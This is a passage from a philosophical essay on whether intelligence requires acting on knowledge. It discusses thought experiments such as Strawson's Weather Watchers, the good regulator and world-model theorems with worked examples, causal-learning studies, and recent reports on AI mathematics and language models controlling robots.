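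The modern case therefore gives almost no support to the strong form of the claim. It better supports the middle form, because Newell makes goals a component of every agent and Sutton makes them the essence of intelligence. But neither requires the goals to last. If someone asks the Courier to deliver one parcel, it has a goal until the parcel arrives. Newell could measure how well it uses its map during the delivery, and afterwards it could have no goal until the next request.

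## The view that a mind could think without acting

A Courier with no parcel to deliver will still use its map when the next request comes. On the separability view, a mind could be intelligent without even this much connection to action. No one has encountered such a mind, so philosophers have tried to describe one and see whether the description contradicts itself.

### Spartans who hide their pain

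The earlier cases of this kind were about pain. Logical behaviourists held that talk about minds is talk about actual and possible behaviour, so a man in pain is one who groans and winces, or would in the right conditions. In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) instead compares pain to a disease. When doctors found the virus that causes polio, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease. On Putnam's account, the word "polio" had always meant whatever normally causes those symptoms, and a cause can occur without its usual effects.

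Putnam then imagines "super-spartans", who think it shameful to show pain. They feel pain and dislike it, but through years of training and great effort of will, they never wince, sob or clench their fists. They sometimes mention their pain, in a pleasant voice. A behaviourist might object that their children still cry, so Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born sharing their parents' ideals. In the last version, the super-spartans stop admitting to pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may still think that another minute of this will make her scream, and that screaming would disgrace her family. If the story is coherent, the fact that someone is in pain does not by itself imply anything about their behaviour.

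Putnam also explains how we could find out whether the super-spartans feel pain. Suppose instruments picked up waves from human brains, and a simple code turned the waves into English sentences that matched what people were thinking. If the same code turned the super-spartans' waves into complaints about pain, it would be ridiculous to put this down to chance. We accept that there is cadmium in the sun on similar grounds, although nobody has gone there to test for it. So we could have evidence of a mind even if it never affected behaviour.

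But Putnam's super-spartans are still agents. *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, a defence of behaviourism, argues that few behaviourists expected everyone in pain to groan. It requires only that a state of mind make some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave. The super-spartans arguably meet that condition, because one who gave up the code of honour would start to groan. They also easily fit the constitutive claim about intelligence, since they constantly use what they know about groans and disgrace to control themselves.

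### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines intelligent creatures without agency. His Weather Watchers are rooted to the surface of their planet and deeply interested in the local weather. They see clouds gather, think about what is coming, and hope for sun. Unlike super-spartans, who hold back their screams, they have no disposition to act, and no muscles or other means of acting.

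This also makes them different from paralysed people. Milligan (2007) points out in *Whimsical Desires* that paralysis is frustrating partly because the person still has dispositions that no longer lead to actions.

People sometimes want things without being disposed to do anything about them, just as a creature might hope for sun. We want our team to win and the rain to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) lists, as possible desires, wanting pi to be a rational number and wanting never to have been born. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, adds a mother who wants her child to apologise without her prompting. She could easily prompt the child, but then she couldn't get what she wants.

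If Weather Watchers are possible, all three forms of the constitutive claim are false. The weak form fails because Weather Watchers have no disposition to use their knowledge in action, even when they badly want something, and the middle form fails because they can't steer toward a goal. They arguably have the ends of their own that the strong form requires, since nobody assigned them their hopes, but that form also fails because their knowledge doesn't guide any action.

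A defender of the claim might say that the Watchers must have the disposition, because a Watcher who had arms and believed that waving them would part the clouds would surely wave. Milligan, following Strawson, replies that this stretches the idea of a disposition too far. He is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, but a heap of the chemicals that make up his body is not, even though it would applaud if someone first assembled it into him. The conditions that trigger a thing's disposition can't include turning it into an agent.

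The reply is right about the heap of chemicals, but a Watcher who already hopes for sun seems much closer to acting. How close she is depends on what is inside her. If part of her brain were ready to send commands to limbs she lacked, she would be like the Courier on its chain, but Strawson's description rules that out. Giving her arms would be like adding wheels to the Atlas, which has nothing inside it that would use them.

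### Whether a Watcher could believe anything

Another way to resist Strawson is to deny that the Watchers have beliefs. In *Mind and Behavior*, McGinn holds that belief is a state that prompts certain kinds of behaviour, though he thinks mental states also have qualities beyond this. If he is right, a Watcher who seems to believe that rain is coming has at most something like a belief.

Even a dispositional account of belief needn't have this result. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* describes the dispositions that go with believing there is beer in the fridge. The believer will look in the fridge when thirsty and offer a guest a beer. She will also say to herself that there is beer, feel surprised if she finds none, and conclude that there is beer in the house. A Watcher who believes it will rain could have all the corresponding inner dispositions. She would be surprised by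 a dry afternoon, and she would infer that the ground will soon be wet. Someone who says that only the outward dispositions make a state a belief has to explain why, and it isn't enough that human beliefs usually come with both.

Roughley thinks Strawson ignores his own warning against generalising from the human case. Strawson ties desire to pleasure and displeasure instead of action, which Roughley thinks is no better justified. He imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who have lost the capacity for pleasure as well. They still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, but they feel nothing either way. They must still be able to believe, because a creature can't want something to be the case unless it has some idea of things being the case. Roughley adds that believing arguably doesn't depend on wanting in the same way. If so, we can take away the standards too and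 imagine a creature that understands the weather and wants nothing, which would be the purest form of the separability view.

Such stories show that nothing in our ordinary idea of a mind obviously rules out a thinker that can't act. But people could once imagine, without contradicting themselves, that water was an element, and intelligence may likewise require something that our idea of it doesn't mention. The Weather Watchers are therefore a good argument against the constitutive claim if it is meant to be true by definition, but a weaker one if it is meant as a discovery about what intelligence is.

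The Watchers also give little help to the Atlas. They are conscious, and in *Mental Reality* Strawson holds that only a being capable of experience has any mental properties. On his view, a chess computer without experience has no mental abilities, even if it plays as well as we do. He says he is expounding this intuition, not arguing for it. Anyone who uses the Watchers to argue that a machine could be intelligent without acting must also claim that intelligence doesn't require experience.

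### Definitions that leave action out

Some researchers define intelligence without mentioning action. The computer designer Jeff Hawkins, in *On Intelligence* (2004), argues that prediction, not behaviour, is the proof of intelligence, and that a person can be intelligent while lying in the dark thinking.

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote. If the data actually come from a program *K* bits long, the expected squared errors of all its predictions add up to at most about 0.35 × *K*, however long the sequence. For a 100-bit source the limit is about 35, so the predictor must eventually become almost perfect. No real computer could run it, but it shows that we can define good prediction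 exactly without giving the predictor any actions to take.

Marcus Hutter later turned this predictor into an ideal agent by adding rewards and a rule for choosing actions. He and Shane Legg based their intelligence formula on that work, and it became one of the best-known definitions of intelligence as achieving goals. The theory behind it therefore has a complete account of knowing before it adds action.

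*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, is more practical. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI on ten equally weighted broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, several kinds of memory, visual and auditory processing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of the machinery attached to it. They also define "self-sustaining AI", which could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence, separately from AGI.

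A system has to answer questions to get a score, and answering is an action in a loose sense. But the examiner uses the answers to find out what the system can do, so they may be evidence of its intelligence rather than part of it. The list includes planning as one part of reasoning, but an examiner can test planning by asking for a plan that nobody will carry out.

Action could still be part of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a checklist for comparing machines with people, and a checklist can omit part of intelligence because that part is hard to test. The prediction account also doesn't explain how a mind chooses which question to answer. Solomonoff's predictor is always given the same question, what the next symbol will be, while Newell's chess system has to choose among endless questions.

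### Agency without intelligence

In *AI as Agency without Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi considers the reverse case, acting without intelligence. He argues that AI has separated agency from intelligence, because engineers have found ways to get tasks done successfully without any need for intelligence. One of his favourite examples is the dishwasher. Engineers built a box that needs only hot water and a timer, rather than a robot that washes plates at a sink like a person, and people load the plates to suit the box. Floridi thinks much of AI's success comes from adapting the surroundings to simple machines in this way.

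Floridi's view is compatible with the constitutive claim, which doesn't imply that a thermostat is intelligent just because it acts. But his view weakens any argument that a machine is intelligent because it succeeds, since the intelligence may belong to whoever designed the box.

The explanation works less well where no one has arranged the surroundings so that a simple process succeeds. Mathematics is one such case. Its rules are exact and a computer can check each step of a proof, but that doesn't make a proof easy to find. If a proof is 1,000 characters long and uses an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10^1699 strings of that length. A machine that tried them in order would eventually find the proof, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe. Floridi can still say that a machine that finds a proof doesn't understand it, but then he is using "intelligence" to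 mean something close to understanding, and we still need a name for the machine's ability to find proofs.

### Is thinking something we do?

The main reply to the Weather Watchers is that thinking is itself a way of acting, whereas the argument so far has treated the two as different things. Strawson was challenging the link between desire and overt behaviour, which, as Milligan notes, he contrasts with the kind of action involved in mental arithmetic. A Watcher who works out how many days have passed since the last storm may therefore be acting.

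Aristotle gives this reply some support. In Book VII, chapter 3 of the *Politics*, he considers a dispute between people who admire the political life and people who would rather avoid it. He agrees with the first group that happiness is activity, but denies that an active life must involve other people. He counts thinking done for its own sake as more active than thinking aimed at some further result. Even with outward actions, he says, we give most credit to the master builder, who directs the work by thinking. He adds that if an active life required outward action, god and the universe could hardly be in a good state, since they have no actions outside themselves.

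Even Aristotle's god acts if contemplation counts as action. But Aristotle describes thinking as an activity done for its own sake, which is nearly the opposite of using knowledge as a means to something else.

Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, attacks the reply more directly, arguing that most of our thoughts simply come to us. Seli (2017), in *Strawson’s Case for Mental Passivity*, explains that Strawson allows only two kinds of mental action. One is volition, and the other is a sort of preparation, in which we set our minds to a problem and get ready to receive whatever thoughts arrive. In Strawson's view, the results of thinking, such as decisions, judgments and creative ideas, aren't actions, because we don't intentionally control them.

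When a woman multiplies 17 by 19 in her head, her decision to try is an action. It then occurs to her that 17 times 20 is 340 and that she should subtract 17, which gives 323. She didn't choose to think of 340, because to choose that thought she would already have needed to have it in mind.

This is a good description of what thinking is like, but it proves less than Strawson wants. Someone looking for her keys doesn't choose to find them under the sofa, but looking for them is still something she does. Similarly, a person can intend to find the product of 17 and 19 without intending the thought "323". Strawson could answer that looking involves steps she controls, such as lifting the cushions, while the steps of her arithmetic come to her as the answer does. That may be true of easy sums, but with a long problem, people stop, decide that an approach is hopeless, and go back to an earlier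 step.

### Choosing what to compute

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) develops a theory of this kind of control for machines. Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do. The paper treats each computation as an action that a system can choose or refuse. The value of a computation is how much the system can expect it to improve the eventual decision, minus the loss from delaying that decision.

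Suppose the Courier can reach the station by the bridge, which always takes 30 minutes, or by the tunnel, which takes 20 minutes when it is open. When the tunnel is flooded, the Courier has to turn back and the trip takes 50 minutes. The tunnel is open on 60% of days like this one, so that route takes 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 32 minutes on average. If the Courier chooses without thinking further, it should take the bridge.

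The Courier also has a tide table and the rule for when the tunnel floods in its memory, but it hasn't combined them. Doing so takes 2 minutes and shows whether the tunnel is open. Six times in ten it will be, and the Courier will get there in 20 minutes. Otherwise it will take the bridge, which takes 30. The average travel time falls to 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24 minutes. A rougher calculation takes 1 minute and gives the right answer 80% of the time. The Courier could also spend a minute working out how many lamp posts there are on the bridge, but that wouldn't help it choose a route.

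| Computation | Average journey afterwards (minutes) | Minutes saved | Minutes spent computing | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tide calculation | 24 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Rough tide calculation | 26.8 | 3.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Counting lamp posts | 30 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The Courier should do the full calculation and then set off. If that calculation took 7 minutes, it would take more time than it saved. Counting the lamp posts has no value because no answer would change the route. The example quantifies Newell's observation that an intelligent system has to work out the truths that matter.

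Choosing which computation to run also takes computation, so Ryle's regress could arise again. Russell and Wefald avoid it by having the system estimate each computation's value with quick, fixed methods that it doesn't reason about.

In the example, thinking is valuable only because of a journey, but the theory works just as well if the value comes from the chance of answering a question correctly. A thinker that never moves could still choose each step of its reasoning because it is likely to lead to the answer. Asking only whether thoughts are intentional actions or things that happen to us also misses that a process can select a thought because it helps to reach an end, even though the thinker never intended it. The woman may not have intended to think of "340", for example, but the thought wasn't random.

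### Proofs from a single prompt

AI mathematics is a real case to compare with the imaginary ones. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026).

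A prompt of this kind gives the model only a goal. Between the prompt and the manuscript, something had to decide which approaches to try and which to drop. If no person did, the model did. The single prompt is therefore a reason to think the model made more of these decisions itself, rather than a sign that it used knowledge without acting.

A sceptic's claim that the model only wrote what a mathematician would be likely to write next might explain a proof of a textbook theorem, but this problem was open, so there was no finished proof to imitate. Text that merely sounds like a proof is almost always wrong, since a single wrong sign can ruin it. If OpenAI trained this model as developers train others, by rewarding correct answers, the model also passes Larry Wright's test for goal-directedness, because it works as it does on account of the results such work tends to produce. Even Richard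 Sutton, who denies that language models have goals, accepts that a system can be given the goal of finding a proof.

So these proofs don't show intelligence without goal-directed search. While it worked on a problem, the model satisfied the weak form of the constitutive claim and very probably the middle form. The proofs don't support the strong form, because OpenAI chose the problems.

Nor do the proofs show that intelligence requires action on the world. Suppose OpenAI had deleted all 722 manuscripts before anyone read them, or had stopped the model just before it wrote out each result. The search would have been exactly as clever. Writing up the proof let people know about the intelligence, but by then the model had already used it. (If the model ran a separate program to check its steps, it did act on something outside itself, though a person can check a short proof in her head.)

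### The pure mathematician

A mathematician could prove theorems in her head and never write one down. Anyone who claims that acting on knowledge is part of intelligence therefore has to say whether thinking counts as acting, and either answer raises a problem for the claim.

If thinking counts as acting, she is intelligent, but the claim that intelligence requires acting on knowledge becomes easy to satisfy. The Atlas satisfies it whenever it picks the steps of a calculation to find a route, and a Weather Watcher would satisfy it by trying to work out when the rain will stop. A defender of the claim who gives this answer has conceded the separability view, which was that a mind could understand the world superbly and do nothing in it.

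If thinking doesn't count as acting, the claim threatens to exclude the mathematician. A real mathematician still counts as intelligent under the weak form, because she would tell us her theorem if we asked and would leave the room if it caught fire. Only a mathematical Weather Watcher, who has no disposition to do anything, fails the test, and a defender might not mind excluding an imaginary creature. But suppose the mathematician gradually becomes one. Over the years she loses her disposition to speak, then to eat, then to do anything at all, while her proofs keep getting better. This version of the claim implies that she stops being intelligent when she loses the last of these dispositions, which is very hard to believe when her proofs have only improved.

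A more defensible version is that intelligence requires that knowledge guide something, whether a physical action or only the next thought. This still excludes an encyclopedia, Ryle's dull chess pupil, and Block's machine with its stored replies. It also fits the arguments of Ryle and Newell, which concerned the use of knowledge and didn't require physical movement. But it doesn't require any aim beyond getting the answer.

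Mathematics is also the easiest subject for a thinker who can't act, because she can test her ideas without touching anything. A Weather Watcher can test hers only by waiting to see what the weather does, and a chemist who couldn't act would have to wait for the right chemicals to mix by accident.

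## Whether acting well requires knowing the world, and the reverse

Some knowledge may depend on action. A chemist who couldn't act would learn slowly, and there may be facts about chemicals that she could never learn. Successful action may also depend on knowledge, since the Moth reaches the station only because somebody happened to hang a lamp there. Researchers have proved theorems about whether successful action requires knowledge, while the case that knowledge requires action rests on a statistical point and on experiments with animals and machines.

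### The good regulator theorem

The 1943 account of feedback explained how a machine can reduce an error, but not what the machine must know to reduce it well. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to show that a good controller has to model what it controls. They hoped this result would give brain science a theoretical basis, because a brain regulates its owner's surroundings for survival.

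They thought that correcting errors after they occur is a primitive way to regulate. Their example is a cow, whose brain has a centre that makes the body generate more heat when the blood cools. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because the skin detects the cold air and the body responds to it before any error appears.

The theorem concerns the state of a system (S), what the regulator does (R), and the outcome that the two produce together (Z). A regulator is successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this variation by entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become harder to predict.

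The proof has two steps. First, suppose that the regulator takes different actions at different times in the same state of the system, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is already more common, so it wasn't the best possible regulator. Now suppose that the different actions all lead to the same outcome. Then varying them achieves nothing, and a simpler regulator would always take the same one. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one action for each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this kind of regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping".

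A controller that heats a room in cold weather, cools it in hot weather and does nothing on mild days always keeps the room at 20 degrees. Its actions correspond to the weather, so it isn't too strange to call it a model of the weather. But a deep cellar stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather, and the controller is too weak to change that. The simplest optimal regulator for the cellar never does anything. It satisfies the theorem, because "do nothing" is a definite action for each kind of weather, but it carries no information about the weather.

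A controller in the cellar that flipped its switches at random would be just as successful, and it wouldn't be a model even in Conant and Ashby's sense. They admit that optimal regulators which aren't models are possible but "unnecessarily complex", so the "every" in their title is wrong by their own account. "Good" is also misleading, since a controller that kept the room at a steady minus 30 would have an entropy of zero.

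*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) offers a repaired version, in which every good regulator does have a model. But the model may be trivial, as in the cellar example, and whether a system has one depends on how an observer chooses to describe the system. Because of this dependence on the observer, the repaired theorem is weak support for the claim that successful action requires knowledge.

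### A world model in the choices

Fifty-five years after the good regulator theorem, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a much stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals that take several steps, then anyone who can question it about those goals can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. They dismiss the earlier theorem because, they argue, having a definite action for each state is no real evidence of a model.

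The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent always has at least two actions to choose from. It also assumes that the chance of an action leading from one state to another never changes, and that the agent sees the whole state at every step, as in chess but not in poker.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For each goal up to some depth, the agent only has to succeed with a probability not too far below the best any agent could manage.

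We can extract the model from the Courier's choices. Suppose a gate opens with probability 0.7 when the Courier pushes it, but we don't know that probability. We give the Courier the goal of pushing the gate ten times, coming back after each attempt. At the start, it must commit to one of two outcomes, either that the gate will open more than *r* times or that it will open at most *r* times, and it succeeds if that outcome occurs. We then change *r* and watch which outcome it picks.

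| *r* | Chance of more than *r* openings | Chance of at most *r* openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.35 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.62 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.85 | At most 8 |

A Courier that chooses well switches when *r* reaches 7. It would switch there only if the gate's probability of opening were between about 0.64 and 0.74, so we can estimate that probability from the Courier's choices without testing the gate. More attempts narrow the range. By asking similar questions about every action in every state, we can recover how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, which is the world model. A less reliable Courier may choose wrongly when the two options are nearly equal, which makes its switching point less precise.

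The theorem puts a limit on the remaining error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

- P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.
- P̂ is the estimate of P that we extract from the agent's choices.
- n is the greatest depth of goal that the agent can handle, and must be more than 1.
- δ is the agent's failure rate. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

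For the gate, with P at 0.7, the largest possible errors are as follows.

| Depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Longer goals can make up for lower reliability. An agent with δ at 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it does so even on goals with a thousand steps, its choices must still reflect the gate's behaviour closely. Rare events are an exception. If the gate opened once in a thousand pushes, an agent with n at 101 and δ at 0.1 could be wrong about that probability by 0.0047, nearly five times its true value, so it might not have learned that the gate opens at all.

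Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified extraction method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their environment.

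### Looking one step ahead

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly.

Suppose the Courier wants to be on the platform one step from now, and it can try the left door or the right door. The left door leads there with probability 0.9 and the right with probability 0.2, so it takes the left. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2, so it only needs to know which door is better. Over many steps, the probabilities themselves matter, because the Courier has to weigh a long route through reliable doors against a short one through an unreliable door.

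Rodney Brooks held that a robot like Allen can use the world as its own model. The theorem doesn't refute him, because it excludes this approach only for agents that can succeed at many different goals over many steps. That ability is closer to what most people mean by intelligence.

### What the agent must know

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that researchers use "world model" for several things, including programs that generate video and simulators that learn from data. In the theorem, it means a set of approximately correct transition probabilities recoverable from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues note that being able to recover these probabilities doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan.

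The theorem covers agents of any construction, including an enormous table that lists a good action for every goal and every history. Such a table, which resembles Block's machine with its stored replies, would contain information about the world because whoever compiled it had to get the entries right. But nothing in the table would predict anything, and we would have to derive predictions from it ourselves. So the theorem proves that successful action over a wide range requires information about the world, but not that it requires understanding or even a representation that the agent consults.

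The method can also miss an agent's knowledge. If an agent has an excellent model but plans badly, its choices won't reveal the model. Richens and colleagues note that a researcher who looked inside the agent might do better. In the extreme case, the Atlas makes no choices, so questioning it about goals would recover nothing from its perfect map.

Even a perfect agent can lack knowledge of cause and effect. Richens and colleagues point out that when two features of the environment change together, an agent can plan for every goal without knowing which feature causes the other. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt had shown that the agent needs this knowledge only if it has to keep succeeding when the environment itself changes. The argument that knowledge requires action starts from the question of how anyone could find out which feature causes the other.

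### Two lamps

Suppose we watch two lamps, A and B, in a house across the street for 100 nights. Both are on for 40 nights and both are off for 40. Only A is on for 10 nights, and only B for another 10. When A is on, B is also on 80% of the time.

Three explanations fit these numbers equally well. Lamp A may come on at random half the time and B may copy it with 80% reliability, or the reverse. A hidden timer may also control both lamps, if each follows it about 89% of the time. Watching for a thousand more nights would make our percentages more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same percentages.

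Now suppose we go into the house and switch the lamps on ourselves, one at a time.

| What is really happening | B is on, after we switch A on | A is on, after we switch B on |
|---|---|---|
| A controls B | 80% | 50% |
| B controls A | 50% | 80% |
| A timer controls both | 50% | 50% |

Each explanation now predicts something different. Researchers who study causes write P(B | A) for the probability that B is on when we see that A is on, and P(B | do(A)) for the probability that B is on when we switch A on ourselves. The first is 80% in every row, but the second depends on which lamp controls which. Switching A on by hand cuts it off from whatever normally controls it, so any connection that remains must run from A to B.

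Sometimes we can learn more from observation. If B always came on a second after A, we could probably rule out B as the cause. In a few cases, the pattern of probabilities among several variables is enough to determine the direction of causation. But usually it isn't, so a mind that only watched would often be left with several explanations that fit everything it had seen.

However, the argument doesn't require the learner to be the one who acts. If a mouse bit through the wire to lamp A and lamp B kept working as before, we could learn something from across the street. We could learn as much by watching a neighbour flip the switches. We need to know that something other than the usual causes has changed A.

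### Kittens on a carousel

Some knowledge might depend more directly on the knower's own movements. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair could walk, and its walking drove a mechanism that moved the other kitten in the same way. Both kittens therefore saw much the same things, but only one changed what it saw by walking.

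Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, an apparatus with a shallow edge on one side and what looks like a deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had been carried showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to move itself to develop normal visual skills.

A 1970 follow-up study by Hein and colleagues makes it unlikely that riding had simply made the passengers sluggish or fearful. They covered one of a kitten's eyes while it walked and the other while it rode. The kitten later passed the test using the eye that had been open during walking, but failed using the other. A sluggish kitten would have done badly with both.

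*Where Is the Action in Perception?* reports a more serious criticism, that the test measured behaviour and not sight. The passengers may have seen the drop but not learned how to move their legs in response. If so, they lacked a movement skill, and it isn't surprising that they couldn't acquire one without moving.

Later work fits this reading. According to *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, the damage is specific to the movement the kittens couldn't watch. Kittens that wore a collar hiding their paws could still extend them toward a surface but couldn't guide them accurately to a target. Mice raised without any link between their movements and what they saw lacked the visual cortex's usual response to a mismatch between the two. The response appeared once the mice first experienced a normal link.

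Other researchers had trouble replicating the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suspected that the passengers had been bored. They gave some kittens toy cars to watch, racing around a track, and let others drive a small cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one. The kittens that drove the cart controlled their own movement without walking, so they hardly count as passive. But the kittens that watched the cars are a real problem for Held and Hein's conclusion, because attention seems to have been enough for them to learn.

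Experiments on people followed a similar course. Held found that people who wore distorting prisms adapted to them if they walked around, but not if somebody pushed them in a wheelchair. Other laboratories then found adaptation in people who moved passively or not at all. By the late 1970s most researchers thought that active movement helps but isn't essential, because it is a good way to get the necessary information but not the only one.

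On balance, the evidence from the kittens suggests that an animal has to make its own movements to learn what they do, or at least that it is very hard to learn this otherwise. It doesn't show that an animal must move to know there is a drop in front of it.

### Reading about other people's experiments

If we can learn which lamp controls which from a neighbour's experiments, we can also learn it from the neighbour's notes on them. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask whether a system could learn to be a scientist by reading about experiments and then carry out new ones successfully.

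Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent only to imitate records of an expert. Each record involved five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one record to the next. The expert set each variable in turn, observed the effect on the others, and used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. D never affected E in the training records. The researchers then gave the agent new systems in which D was the strongest influence on E, and asked it to increase E. The agent experimented, discovered the link, and used it to achieve results close to the best possible.

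The agent's choices matched the expert's much more closely than they matched the simple rule of repeating whichever action had worked best during its experiments, so it wasn't just following that rule. It wasn't relying on correlations either. In a further test with ten variables, a cue indicated which five mattered, and the agent experimented only on those five, even for combinations it had never met in training.

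Without ever acting, the agent learned how to find out about causes, but it still had to experiment to learn the causes in a new system. Lampinen and colleagues found that only observing the new system was not enough. The records the agent learned from also had to contain somebody's experiments. The researchers compare this to reading a scientific paper, whose data come from experiments even if the reader did not carry them out.

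The same reasoning applies to language models, since the text they learn from is full of accounts of people changing something and reporting the result. Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a model trained only to predict text, on a written game about objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. Only one of these features mattered, and the model had to run experiments to find out which. They first showed it four worked examples in which the answer was always one of the same two features. The model could then solve games in which the answer was the third, but only if the examples included explanations of the reasoning.

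This counts against Richard Sutton's claim that predicting text gives a system no model of the world, though the game was small and the model had good examples to follow. Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that passive learning is as good as active learning. People, animals and machines often learn faster when they choose their own experiments, because they can try whatever would answer their question, while a passive learner depends on someone else having tried it.

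### Language models with bodies

A larger test is whether systems that learned mostly from text can control a body. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) describes a benchmark in which language models operate a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A model gets five practice attempts at each of ten tasks. It may keep only the notes and programs it wrote when it moves on to ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

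The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal when the robot had nothing to carry. But the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none left any laundry in the washing machine.

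量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control a real two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The model succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months before. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI model had managed in 143 previous attempts.

These results make it hard to argue that a system must grow up in a body to know how to use one. But they don't show knowledge gained entirely without action, because such models have also had reinforcement learning, even if little or none of it involved a robot. The five practice attempts are also a form of acting, and the notes from them may contain information that text doesn't supply, such as how far the arm moves when the model sends it a particular command. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams,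 2026) describes an earlier Astra model that took five rounds to paint the Golden Gate Bridge correctly with a cheap robot arm.

Chinchilla is the clearer case because it had learned only from text, but it played a much easier game. To separate the two influences, somebody would have to have a powerful model that had never had any reinforcement learning control the humanoid without practice. I expect it would do worse, but not as badly as a system that knew nothing about pianos, gravity or arms.

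### Why a necessary link isn't a definition

Action depends on knowledge more strictly than knowledge depends on action. An agent that succeeds at many long tasks must carry information about its world, however it is designed. Learning what causes what usually requires someone or something to intervene, but the knower can be a different person, even in a different century. The Atlas, for example, could have got its map from surveyors who walked every street.

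This helps people who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter's formula counts only actions and rewards. But if something like the world-model theorem holds across the environments they consider, an ignorant agent can't score well for long, so the formula measures knowledge indirectly.

The theorem helps much less with the constitutive claim. It shows that an agent that acts successfully has knowledge. The constitutive claim needs an argument that if something is intelligent, its knowledge guides its actions, and we can't get that by reversing the theorem. A weather simulation contains a detailed model of the atmosphere but doesn't pursue anything. Someone could deny that the simulation is intelligent, but they would need a reason other than the theorem.

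Even if acting well required knowing the world, and the reverse, that wouldn't show that acting on knowledge is part of intelligence. To show that, we would need to know what intelligence consists of, and not only what regularly accompanies it. Every animal with a heart may also have kidneys, and vice versa, but having kidneys isn't part of what it is to have a heart. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a related point against people who use the good regulator theorem to argue that machines are conscious. The theorem states a requirement for regulation, which a thermostat arguably meets, but nobody concludes that a thermostat is conscious.

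## Knowing without acting in people and in language models

The theorems describe agents that already act successfully, but real people and machines sometimes have knowledge that doesn't affect what they do. If using knowledge is part of intelligence, a person who has knowledge and doesn't use it should count as less intelligent for that reason alone.

### Rules that people can state but don't follow

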